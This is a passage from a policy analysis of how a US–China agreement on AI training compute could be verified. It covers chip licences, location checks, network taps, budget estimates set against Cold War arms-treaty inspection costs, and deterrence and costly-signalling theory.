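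Expiring licences make an agreement harder to break. If a government refused to let inspectors in, for example, its data centres would shut down as their licences ran out, and the inspectors would not have to prove what was inside. With weekly renewals, China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents would need about 58 million licences a year. Software could issue them, but a long outage or a political dispute at the regulator would also stop honest owners from doing permitted work.

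Whoever signs the licences could also use them for other purposes. If the United States alone signed the licences for Nvidia chips in China, it could withhold renewals during a trade dispute. If every licence needed both governments' signatures, each could shut down the other's data centres. If either signature were enough, each government could license its own chips, and the system would restrain neither. Petrie suggests accepting a licence when, for example, two-thirds of an approved group of regulators have signed it. The United States and China would then have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

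Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" to limit the damage from abuse. A chip whose licence had expired would still work, but only in small groups or with approved models, so a government that withheld renewals could prevent new training runs but not shut down hospitals' or banks' AI services. Any loophole in these rules would be hard to close, though, because owners could refuse later updates.

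Chip owners could also bind themselves without letting anyone else switch off their chips. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, an owner sets a rule on the chips for a fixed period and cannot remove it early, and other parties can verify that the rule is in place. The rule lapses when the period ends, whereas a chip stops working when its licence expires. A binding commitment would therefore suit a temporary agreement better. Parties who wanted it to continue could promise to renew it some time before it ended, so that a missed renewal would warn the others.

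### Chips already sold

As introduced, the Chip Security Act applies before a chip is exported or transferred abroad. It would not cover a chip already in a foreign data centre until someone transferred it. The Act also does not cover Huawei's chips, which only China could require to carry location checks or licences.

Software updates could add location checks or licences to some existing chips. IAPS thinks that a firmware update could probably add location checks to current Nvidia and AMD chips. Petrie judged from Nvidia's documents that the H100 already has the security features that offline licences need. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so licences might need new chips. Chips without protected memory or a secure way of starting up could not enforce a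 licence reliably, whatever software they received. For flexHEGs, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding hardware to existing chips as well as changing their firmware.

Owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That could persuade a cloud company that wants more chips, but someone with smuggled chips has no warranty. Even a small share of chips without the update could matter, as with the chips exempted from logging.

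For chips that cannot report their location, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. The regulator picks a serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. As with sampling chip logs, a few hundred requests would probably expose an owner who had diverted 1 per cent of a large stock. The disruption would be small, since data centres already remove faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. Embassy staff would need training to spot copied serial numbers. Under the reference agreement, American companies would have to send chips to Chinese consulates on the same terms, and they might object to handing a rival their newest hardware even for a day.

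## What it would cost to verify one agreement

A budget for the reference agreement has to cover the devices at declared sites, the research needed before they can be used, the chips that re-run sampled work, the inspectors and the search for undeclared sites. One estimate for the devices comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), known as Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview about the plan with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

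### Testing Plan A's estimate

Rodriguez and Cox give no derivation, but a rough calculation links the percentage to the total. Epoch AI's 15.7 million H100-equivalents at identified companies and 1.12 million in China make about 17 million. This assumes that all the identified companies fall on the American side of the agreement. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* values a unit of 256 H100s at about $10 million, or $39,000 per chip. At a round $40,000, the 17 million are worth $680 billion, and 0.1 to 1 per cent of that is $0.7 billion to $6.8 billion. The percentage and the total in Plan A's estimate therefore agree, though one may simply have been calculated from the other. Newer chips give more computing per dollar, so $680 billion is probably too high.

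The World Economic Forum (2026) reported in April that the five largest American cloud and AI infrastructure companies had committed $660 billion to $690 billion of capital spending for 2026. Tom's Hardware later put the figure at about $725 billion for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone. Plan A's percentages for new data centres would add $0.7 billion to $7.3 billion a year to the $725 billion. That total includes some spending on things other than AI data centres, but it excludes all spending by China.

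Cankaya's estimate is a better test because it starts from the price of the parts. Tapping the cables that leave a site would take about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each. These come to $885,000, or 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 cost to build, and allow for 100 times the expected traffic. Taps on the network between chips and storage would add 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's cost, and taps on the network between the chips themselves 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

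All three kinds together would cost between 0.5 and 2 per cent. Plan A's lower figure of 0.1 per cent would cover little more than taps at the edge of the site. Cankaya thinks edge taps could be enough in theory, because every instruction and result must cross the edge. But an owner could hide messages in the timing or labelling of the data, and Cankaya calls the amount that could leak this way the most important unknown.

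Even the expensive taps can miss a training run. Google can link more than 9,000 of its chips in one group, and Cankaya notes that a whole frontier run could finish inside such a group without sending data through a tap placed between groups. Many newer systems also connect the chips in a rack with copper cable, which a simple optical splitter cannot tap. Cankaya expects equipment for tapping copper to be costly and to take at least a year to reach production.

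These percentages cover only the taps. If the trusted cluster that re-runs the work has 1 per cent as many chips as the site it checks, it adds roughly another 1 per cent to the cost. That alone would reach Plan A's upper figure, so Plan A's estimate is plausible for a partial system but too low for a full one.

### What inspectors have cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) gives the most detailed official figures for inspections. It draws on two years of experience with the INF treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles. It also forecasts the cost of START, which would limit long-range nuclear weapons, and of two treaties limiting underground nuclear tests. The table shows American costs only. The last two columns assume that US prices are two and a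 half times their 1990 level.

| Treaty | One-time cost, 1990 dollars | Yearly cost, 1990 dollars | One-time cost, 2026 dollars | Yearly cost, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | $300–520 million | $35–75 million | $0.75–1.3 billion | $90–190 million |
| START (forecast) | $410–1,830 million | $100–390 million | $1.0–4.6 billion | $250–980 million |
| Nuclear test treaties (forecast) | $85–200 million | $50–100 million | $210–500 million | $125–250 million |

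More than half of START's one-time cost was for destroying American missiles, silos and other equipment, which the reference agreement does not require. Without that, START would have cost about $0.4 billion to $1.9 billion to set up, in 2026 dollars.

The study also priced single short-notice inspections, each of which required ten people for two to seven days. The analysts counted twice that time in pay to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. Including travel, a visit to a Warsaw Pact base cost the United States $22,000 to $115,000, and hosting a visit at an American base cost $18,000 to $115,000. Together, the visitor's and host's costs come to $100,000 to $575,000 per inspection in today's dollars.

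Permanent inspectors cost far more. About 30 Americans watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and a new team replaced them roughly every three weeks. The post cost the United States $10 million to $20 million a year, and hosting the Soviet team at a factory in Utah cost another $20 million to $30 million. A post at a data centre would cost $75 million to $125 million a year in 2026 dollars if the visitors and the host spent as much. Posts at all 96 sites on Epoch AI's map would cost $7 billion to $12 billion a year, which is at least as much as Plan A allows for all its initial hardware.

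Checking a declared run could cost several times as much as the chips it uses up, if inspectors spent as much on each run as the United States expected to spend on monitoring each Soviet test under the test treaties. The budget analysts expected it to monitor two to six Soviet tests a year. Dividing the yearly cost by the number of tests gives roughly $20 million to $125 million per test in 2026 dollars. The worked example's 30-day run on 10,000 H100s uses up about $6.6 million worth of chips, if a $40,000 chip lasts five years.

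### A low and a high budget

The following budget for the reference agreement is in 2026 dollars and covers both countries. Start-up costs are for equipping the existing 17 million H100-equivalents, and yearly costs include equipping $725 billion worth of new data centres.

| Item | Low case | High case | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps | Site edge and storage: 0.31% of site cost | Also between chips: 2.01% | $2.1–13.7 billion | $2.2–14.6 billion |
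| Chips for re-running | 0.1% of all chips | 1.3% of all chips | $0.7–8.8 billion | $0.7–9.4 billion |
| Inspectors | 96 sites, four visits a year at $100,000 | 1,325 sites, four visits a year at $575,000 | – | $0.04–3.0 billion |
| Preparing sites for visits | 96 sites at $0.6 million | 1,325 sites at $2.5 million | $0.06–3.3 billion | – |
| Satellite and record searches | Existing satellites, 50 analysts | One new satellite, 500 analysts, 304 extra visits | $0–3.8 billion | $0.01–0.3 billion |
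| Research | 100 people for two years | 1,000 people for five years | $0.1–2.5 billion | – |
| **Total** | | | **$2.9–32 billion** | **$3.0–27 billion** |

The tap prices come from Cankaya, and the prices of visits and site preparation come from the Congressional Budget Office. The 1.3 per cent for re-running is the amount Choi and colleagues needed for their checks on training data. Applying it to every chip is pessimistic, since many chips never train a model. The 0.1 per cent is a guess that assumes random sampling, as in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

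The 1,325 sites are Pilz and Heim's upper figure for data centres above 10 megawatts. The 304 extra visits come from the earlier example of a search with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The four visits a year, the numbers of analysts and researchers, and their annual costs ($200,000 per analyst and $500,000 per researcher) are invented.

Taps are the largest item, at about 70 per cent of the start-up cost in the low case and 43 per cent in the high case. The chips for re-running are second. The start-up cost fits Plan A's "single-digit billions" in the low case but is several times larger in the high case. The yearly cost equals 0.4 per cent of spending on new data centres in the low case and 3.8 per cent in the high case. Cankaya's target for monitoring hardware is under 5 per cent, and ideally under 1 per cent.

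Inspectors account for about 1 per cent of yearly costs in the low case and 11 per cent in the high case. Finding enough of them might be harder than paying them. If each works 230 days a year, the low case needs about 67 inspectors and the high case about 3,200, which is more than 11 times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The high case includes a new satellite because the Congressional Budget Office, relying on unofficial sources, put the price of one KH-11 imaging satellite at about $1.5 billion in 1990. The office thought such purchases unlikely, since existing satellites already gathered much of the information for other purposes. The same reasoning applies to data centres, which intelligence agencies probably watch already.

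Research is a small part of either total, but most of the other spending has to wait for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, while Harack and colleagues allow five. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist. One of the more advanced projects, described in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is still a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200s.

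Judging by the arms treaties, $100 million for research would probably be tight. The Congressional Budget Office expected START to need $125 million to $375 million in 2026 dollars, although START used much simpler technology. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which checked that no banned missile left the factory inside the casing of a permitted one, cost about $100 million in today's money, including development.

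Protecting secrets could also cost much more than the estimate in the table. Before Soviet inspectors arrived in Utah, the United States reportedly spent about $100 million, or $250 million in today's money, on securing communications near the factory. Similar work at all 96 mapped AI sites would cost $24 billion, more than any other item in the budget. But most data centres are not next to sensitive military communications, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

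### Idle chips, slower training and late models

None of these totals includes the computing that owners lose. A $40,000 chip that lasts five years costs its owner about $22 a day, whether or not it is working. If it lasts only three years, each idle day costs $37. These figures are cautious because they leave out the cost of the money tied up in the chip, which Epoch AI includes when it spreads the cost of a data centre over its lifetime. They also depend heavily on how long chips stay useful. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* finds that small changes in the assumed lifespan move total AI investment by hundreds of billions of dollars.

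Switching off all 17 million H100-equivalents, at $22 a day each, would cost $373 million a day, or $136 billion a year. Eight days would cost as much as the start-up budget in the low case, and 12 weeks would cost as much as in the high case.

Some idle time is hard to avoid. If every site had to shut for a week while engineers fitted taps, owners would lose $2.6 billion worth of computing, more than the taps would cost in the low case. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would go further and move chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can visit. If the move put each chip out of use for a month, the lost computing would be worth about $11 billion, more than Plan A's estimate for the initial hardware.

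The largest cost would arise if the agreement took effect before the checks were ready. If the governments required unverified chips to stay off, a wait of one to two years would cost $136 billion to $272 billion. Over five years, the loss would equal the full $680 billion value of the chips, which would by then be worn out or obsolete. The reference agreement does not forbid unverified computing, so the governments could instead accept weaker evidence during the wait. Keeping only a tenth of the chips off would cost about $14 billion a year.

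Checks can also slow down working chips. Suppose half of all chips were training models, and exact repeatability made training take 60.5 per cent longer, the most that Rhyner and colleagues measured with larger inputs. Those chips would do 38 per cent less work in a year, a loss of about $26 billion. With Donaghy and colleagues' slower method, the loss would be about $55 billion. For developers that already train with exact repeatability, such as DeepSeek, the extra loss could be close to zero.

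The next table combines these losses with the budget for start-up and one year of operation.

| Case | Budget | Computing lost | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget, sites off for a week | $6 billion | $2.6 billion | Taps ($4.4 billion) |
| High budget, sites off for a month, training 60.5% slower | $59 billion | $37 billion | Taps ($28 billion) |
| Low budget, a tenth of chips off all year | $6 billion | $14 billion | Idle chips |
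| No trusted devices, all chips off all year | $0.2 billion | $136 billion | Idle chips |

The last case has the smallest budget because it pays only for inspectors, site preparation, searches and research. A government that looked only at its own spending might therefore think a shutdown was the cheapest option. Early research also looks cheap by comparison, since even the $2.5 billion in the high case is less than a full shutdown would cost in a week.

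Delays to single training runs are harder to price. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips and that its hardware will cost $200 billion. Spread over a five-year life, that is $110 million a day, so a two-week wait for an inspector's approval would cost $1.5 billion if the machine stood idle. Its owner would probably give it other work in the meantime. The main loss would then be the income forgone because the model reached customers two weeks late.

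Lost income can be much larger than the cost of the idle chip time. In one of Cankaya's examples, a unit of 256 chips earns $100,000 a day from answering users, or about $390 per chip. This assumes 50 billion tokens a day, but the speed given elsewhere in the same research note would produce only about 33 billion, worth $260 per chip. Neither figure applies to the whole stock. At $390 a day each, all 17 million chips would earn $2.4 trillion a year, more than three times the $725 billion that the four companies plan to invest. Still, the example shows why the owner of a busy site would fear a false alarm. Stopping 100,000 chips for a week would cost $15 million in chip time and up to $270 million in lost sales, while the inspection itself would cost under $0.6 million.

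### Who pays

Under the arms treaties, the inspecting country generally paid for its own staff and their flights, and the host paid for escorts, local travel, food and lodging. Under the nuclear test treaties, however, the inspecting country was expected to pay for nearly everything except the construction of lodgings. Governments could also decide how much certainty to pay for. The Soviet Union did without an X-ray machine in Utah. It also flew many of its inspectors on Aeroflot, its commercial airline, which saved money but gave the Americans more warning.

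Hosting inspections can cost a government far more than carrying them out abroad. For inspections of suspected sites under START, the Congressional Budget Office expected the United States to spend $1 million to $2 million a year in the Soviet Union but as much as $100 million a year at home. Its estimates allowed for compensating private factory owners for lost output. AI data centres are also mostly private, and an hour of lost work there is expensive. Requiring the inspecting government to pay compensation for false alarms would give it a reason to check its evidence before asking a site to stop work. The rule would also discourage some justified inspections, so the parties might apply it only to visits beyond an agreed yearly number.

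A charge on each chip could be used to make data-centre owners pay for the taps and for the chips used in re-running. Spread over 17 million H100-equivalents, the start-up budget comes to about $170 per chip in the low case and $1,900 in the high case, or 0.4 to 4.7 per cent of the assumed price. Cloud companies would probably pass much of this charge on to the developers who rent from them. Only chip and switch makers can add taps to the copper links inside their own racks, so they would have to do that part of the work. Cankaya expects a tap built into a switch chip to take up very little space.

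Governments would be the natural source of money for research and inspectors. A company that developed a trusted tap would bear the whole cost, while its rivals and both governments would share the benefit. It is less clear how the two countries should divide the bill. China has about 7 per cent of the chips in this budget, so American companies would pay for nearly everything if the charge were per chip. If the countries split the bill equally, China would pay about 14 times as much per chip as the United States.

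The Congressional Budget Office expected START and a parallel treaty on conventional forces in Europe to cut American defence spending by at least $9 billion a year in 1990 dollars, far more than verification would cost. The reference agreement would produce no such savings because it only requires governments to declare training runs. In this respect, it is closer to the nuclear test treaties. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (1991) reported that both countries had already limited their tests for 15 years without formal verification, and that ratification mainly added the cost of verifying compliance.

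## When a costly check binds the party that accepts it

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. An August 2026 War on the Rocks article on AI monitoring describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

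The gap had once been wider. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Washington suggested 20 inspections in 1960. In November 1961, Moscow withdrew its own offer of three and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In April 1963, the United States and Britain proposed a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

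An invented example shows how much the extra inspections would have helped. Suppose seismometers record 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and an inspector who visits the site of a test always finds evidence. Three random visits would catch at least one test 28 per cent of the time, and seven would do so 55 per cent of the time, a gain of about seven percentage points per extra visit. If better instruments identified 25 of the tremors as natural, three visits would succeed 50 per cent of the time, almost as often as seven visits without those instruments. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted, although Washington still maintained that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

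Each visit would also have let foreigners look around Soviet territory. Khrushchev often said that more than three a year would be "tantamount to spying", according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. But how much inspectors saw would depend on where they went. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in a 1963 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that 73 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three visits for the whole country and adding three for these areas alone. A naval base in Kamchatka could be off limits. Wiesner judged that this would deter secret tests about as well as six visits anywhere, presumably because inspectors could save the three countrywide visits for the remaining quarter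 of the earthquakes.

The two governments did not agree on a number, and Wiesner was unsure whether the Soviet Union wanted a ban at all. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which then became routine, as the National Security Archive notes.

### When cheating does not pay

A government that weighs up the consequences will keep an agreement if:

G < p × L

A party to the agreement would gain G by cheating, but would lose L if the other side detected the breach in time to respond, which has probability p. Cheating leaves the party worse off on average only if p × L is greater than G. If G is 10 and L is 40, p must exceed 25 per cent to deter cheating. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 8, so the party still comes out ahead by 2 on average. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the gain.

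Detection counts only if it is timely. If inspectors eventually find 90 per cent of violations but only a quarter of those in time, p is 22.5 per cent and the agreement fails this test. If a timely response also takes away what the cheat gained, p can be lower, because the condition becomes (1 − p) × G < p × L and a p above 20 per cent is enough.

These percentages are far below the 90 or 95 per cent that designers of compute checks usually aim for. If 0.1 per cent of an owner's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, a check needs about 290 random samples to have a 25 per cent chance of finding it, a tenth of the number needed for a 95 per cent chance. A government that doubts its estimates of G and L would want some margin, but each further increase in the chance of detection costs more than the last and adds less deterrence.

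False alarms weaken deterrence, because a party that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If the chance of wrongly punishing an honest party is q, the condition becomes G < (p − q) × L. In the same example, if q is 5 per cent, p must exceed 30 per cent.

L depends on what the other side does after finding a breach. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If the other side responded to only half of the breaches it detected, the expected loss would fall from 40 to 20, and p would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. If it responded to a quarter, even a perfect check could not deter cheating. One draft US–China agreement would raise L by leaving data centres exposed if a party withdrew.

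The informal halt to nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 suggests that an agreement's survival does not always depend on whether violations can be detected. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the halt held for nearly three years despite doubts about verification, until Moscow resumed testing. Moscow apparently thought the benefits of testing outweighed the consequences of leaving.

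G depends on what the agreement forbids. Coe and Vaynman note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that an agreement allowing a country 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a few hidden weapons would make less difference. The reference agreement has a similar advantage because it allows training runs of any size, as long as they are declared. A party that cheats gains secrecy and perhaps surprise, but it could have built the same model without cheating. Under an outright ban, cheating could give a party a model that its rival has promised not to build. If that model gave it a lasting lead, G might exceed any loss the rival could impose.

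### Costs that persuade and costs that restrain

With a commitment device, a party can gain by limiting its own choices. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a commitment as credible when others believe the party will follow through.

An expense can also reveal what kind of party is paying it. The economist Michael Spence described this in a 1973 model of the job market. In the version in Eric Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling*, able workers produce 5.5 and others produce 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. If employers pay educated workers 5.5 and uneducated workers 2, education raises pay by 3.5. If education costs able workers less than 3.5 and other workers more, only able workers will study, so a diploma identifies them even if their studies taught them nothing.

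The signal works because education costs the less able worker more. An expense that honest and dishonest parties bear equally sends no such signal. Suppose a monitoring system costs each government 5. An honest government values the agreement at 12, while a dishonest one values it at 20 because it expects to cheat later. Both will pay, so a rival that thought they were equally likely to be honest or dishonest has no reason to change its mind. Raising the cost to 15 would make matters worse, because only the dishonest government would still pay.

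In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The problem they find is that an aggressive government would gain more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals, so it would willingly make sacrifices to look peaceful.

Political scientists distinguish these effects by when a party incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on its behaviour. In 1997, James Fearon separated a sunk cost, which a government incurs whether or not it keeps its word, from a tied-hands cost, which it incurs only if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more. The table gives examples of all four in a compute agreement.

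| | Paid whatever the party does | Depends on whether it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: network taps already installed | Reducible cost: a deposit it recovers by complying |
| Paid later | Instalment cost: inspectors' salaries for the next ten years | Tied-hands cost: sanctions after a breach |

A sunk cost lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so it does not restrain later choices. Suppose a government gains G = 10 by cheating, loses L = 40 if it is caught, and has a p = 20 per cent chance of being caught. Complying is worth 0 and cheating is worth 2 on average. If the government has already spent 5 on monitoring equipment, these values fall to −5 and −3, but cheating is still better by 2. The difference would be the same if it had spent 50, unless the equipment also raised p.

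By this reasoning, spending money on checks does not bind anyone. The high setup budget for verifying the reference agreement was about 11 times the low one, but the more expensive system would be a stronger deterrent only if it detected more violations or detected them sooner.

A partial counterargument draws on *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Hong and Zhao, 2015), which models a person who gives too much weight to the present and so tends to underinvest. The person may pay a cost now to make themselves carry on later. A government that had built an expensive inspectorate might likewise be reluctant to waste it. But the model concerns one person's self-control, and a new government might feel no attachment to its predecessor's project.

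If a government forfeits a deposit D when a breach comes to light in time, the condition for compliance becomes G < p × (L + D). In the same example, any deposit above 10 would make compliance the better choice even if p were 20 per cent. Patell and Guest consider such escrow arrangements among the more promising options, partly because they do not rely on voters to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. But governments have little experience with them. The United States and China would need to find a holder they both trusted to release or keep the money, and even a large deposit might look small compared with the gains from powerful AI.

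Patell and Guest also warn that a government's aims can change after it makes a promise, because new leaders take over or because power makes existing leaders more ambitious. But changes of government may also help states reach agreements. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

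Experiments suggest that people find sunk costs more convincing than this theory implies. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war. The threat had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only at 10, while a reducible cost did so even at 2. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that sunk and tied-hands costs also influenced members of Israel's parliament.

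The experiments tested hypothetical threats, and a promise of restraint might work differently. They also measured what observers believed, not whether the country kept its word. If the results also apply to promises, an expensive monitoring programme could reassure a rival without making cheating less attractive, which would be worse than having no effect.

### Friction that lengthens breakout time

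Even when a check's monetary cost does not bind a party, the check can still bind it by slowing a forbidden run. The slowdown lengthens breakout time, which leaves more time to detect the run and respond.

Suppose inspectors visit a site at one random moment in every 30 days and recognise a forbidden run 90 per cent of the time. The governments then need ten days to confirm the finding and respond. A site with 20,000 H100s can cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about 15 days, so inspectors must visit in the first five days to leave time for a response. The chance of timely detection is 5/30 × 90 per cent, or 15 per cent. If friction doubles the length of the run to 30 days, a visit in the first 20 days is early enough, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. The example with G = 10 and L = 40 requires a 25 per cent chance, so the inspections meet the requirement only with the longer run.

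The friction a check adds binds the owner only if the owner cannot remove it quickly. Software that makes training exactly repeatable slows it down, but an owner planning to cheat could switch back to ordinary software. Storing chips in a distant warehouse is harder to undo, because moving and reinstalling them might take weeks and would be visible from outside. Sealed equipment that limits the speed of the links between groups of chips also binds the owner if inspectors would notice its removal.

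Friction also burdens honest owners. Keeping every chip switched off would lengthen breakout time, but it would waste $373 million of computing a day at the prices used for the verification budget. A limit on links between groups of chips slows large training runs, which the agreement restricts, far more than it slows answers to users. Declared training would still need an exemption or a separate site.

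*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that firm commitments can prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and can be used for extortion or brinkmanship. For example, a system that automatically disabled chips after an alarm could punish an honest party before anyone had checked whether the alarm was a mistake.

### What access gives away

Coe and Vaynman use a formal model to explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms. In the model, one state could arm secretly while another monitors it. The state being monitored will comply if:

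δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the two states' combined gain from having a deal rather than the punishment that follows its collapse. W is what conflict would be worth to the cheating state once it had new weapons, V is what it would receive under the punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period.

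This condition is a fuller version of G < p × L. The left side is the benefit a cheating state could lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to arm. The chance of success, λ, appears on both sides because the rival learns about the weapons once they exist. In general, the faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to monitor it, as with breakout time.

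Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would end up where it would have been without an agreement, and would lose the savings the deal offered. Both sides are better off under the deal, so monitoring never has to be quite perfect.

Inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable, what other weapons it holds or whom they could recruit as a spy. Coe and Vaynman conclude that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than is safe, no agreement can work.

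In their starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubt about its weapons contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

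Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in negotiations between the superpowers, and the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. This suggests the problem is common, but their cases don't show that it was always decisive. Panda and James McKeon say in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political. Coe and Vaynman's reply to this kind of argument is that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because the checks they demand would expose too much.

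The model makes two simplifications that matter when it is applied to compute. It allows for missed violations but not false alarms, and it treats the cost of monitoring as negligible. The second assumption is reasonable for devices and inspectors, whose budget was small compared with spending on new data centres, but not for an agreement that keeps most chips idle until the devices are ready.

The August article in War on the Rocks applies the trade-off to a deal much like the reference agreement, in which parties declare runs in advance. It places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to identify from outside, and biotechnology, where a fermenter might make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large data centre is visible, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Someone checking a declared run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its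 computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

The article proposes separating the compliance answer from the secret, a requirement it calls "filterability". The inspected party would have to be able to check what the monitors had collected, kept and disclosed, since a promise to ignore other information would not be enough. A trusted cluster that reports only "match" or "no match" partly meets this requirement, as do zero-knowledge proofs.

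Even narrow answers can reveal more when combined. A series of reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of when chips were unavailable might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with power use, satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until better AI systems could extract more. The War on the Rocks article therefore argues that better analysis increases both detection and exposure. It also describes the claim that filterability would withstand a determined government as conjecture.

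Some of this leakage would be fairly easy to reduce. The parties could, for example, release results in batches at fixed times, or have each report cover a month instead of a day. But longer gaps between reports delay detection, and the largest sites can cross the threshold within days. The parties would have to bargain over the timing of reports, much as their predecessors bargained over whether to allow three visits or seven.

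### Does anyone want checks to be expensive?

Hardly anyone argues for making compute checks costly on purpose. The closest work is on costly signals in AI policy. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) applies Quek's four types of costly signal to governments and AI companies. It classes public commitments to test models as tied hands, licensing and large testing facilities as sunk costs, and investment in more interpretable models as reducible costs. It classes continued verification and accounting for chips in data centres as instalment costs.

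CSET considers such signals valuable for international stability but warns that the openness they require can conflict with privacy and security. Its classification also shows that expense alone is not enough to judge a signal. Patell and Guest argue that instalment costs have the same weakness as sunk ones in their setting, since an aggressive government would pay them while waiting for its chance. If chip accounting restrains anyone, it is by making a hidden run easier to detect. Both works support costs that reveal intentions or change incentives, but this does not justify making checks more expensive than necessary.

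*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) questions whether credible commitments are always the right goal for AI developers. Outsiders may lack the power to demand them, and AI work is often too complex for anyone to judge whether a developer has kept its word. The paper suggests looking for other evidence of trustworthiness, which could help with company pledges that no treaty backs. This approach is less helpful to two rival governments, which will want evidence that does not depend on judging each other's character.

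The opposing case is that less burdensome checks are better because parties will accept and maintain them. Cold War history gives this some support. Most of the agreements that Coe and Vaynman examine limited weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the two sides accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought these would expose little. Panda argues that good verification should help governments avoid planning for the worst case. Moderate evidence that a rival is complying can do that, but demanding near-certainty may leave governments with no agreement and no evidence.

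The recent AI dialogue and incident channel between Washington and Beijing are what War on the Rocks calls confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. The two governments could agree on them quickly because they restrict nothing. But that also means they don't bind either government, since neither can be caught breaking a rule or lose anything for doing so.

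The low cost of a check can also lead the parties to limit whatever is easiest to monitor. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did this, and the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground. MIRI's warning about small data centres concerns the same kind of shift.

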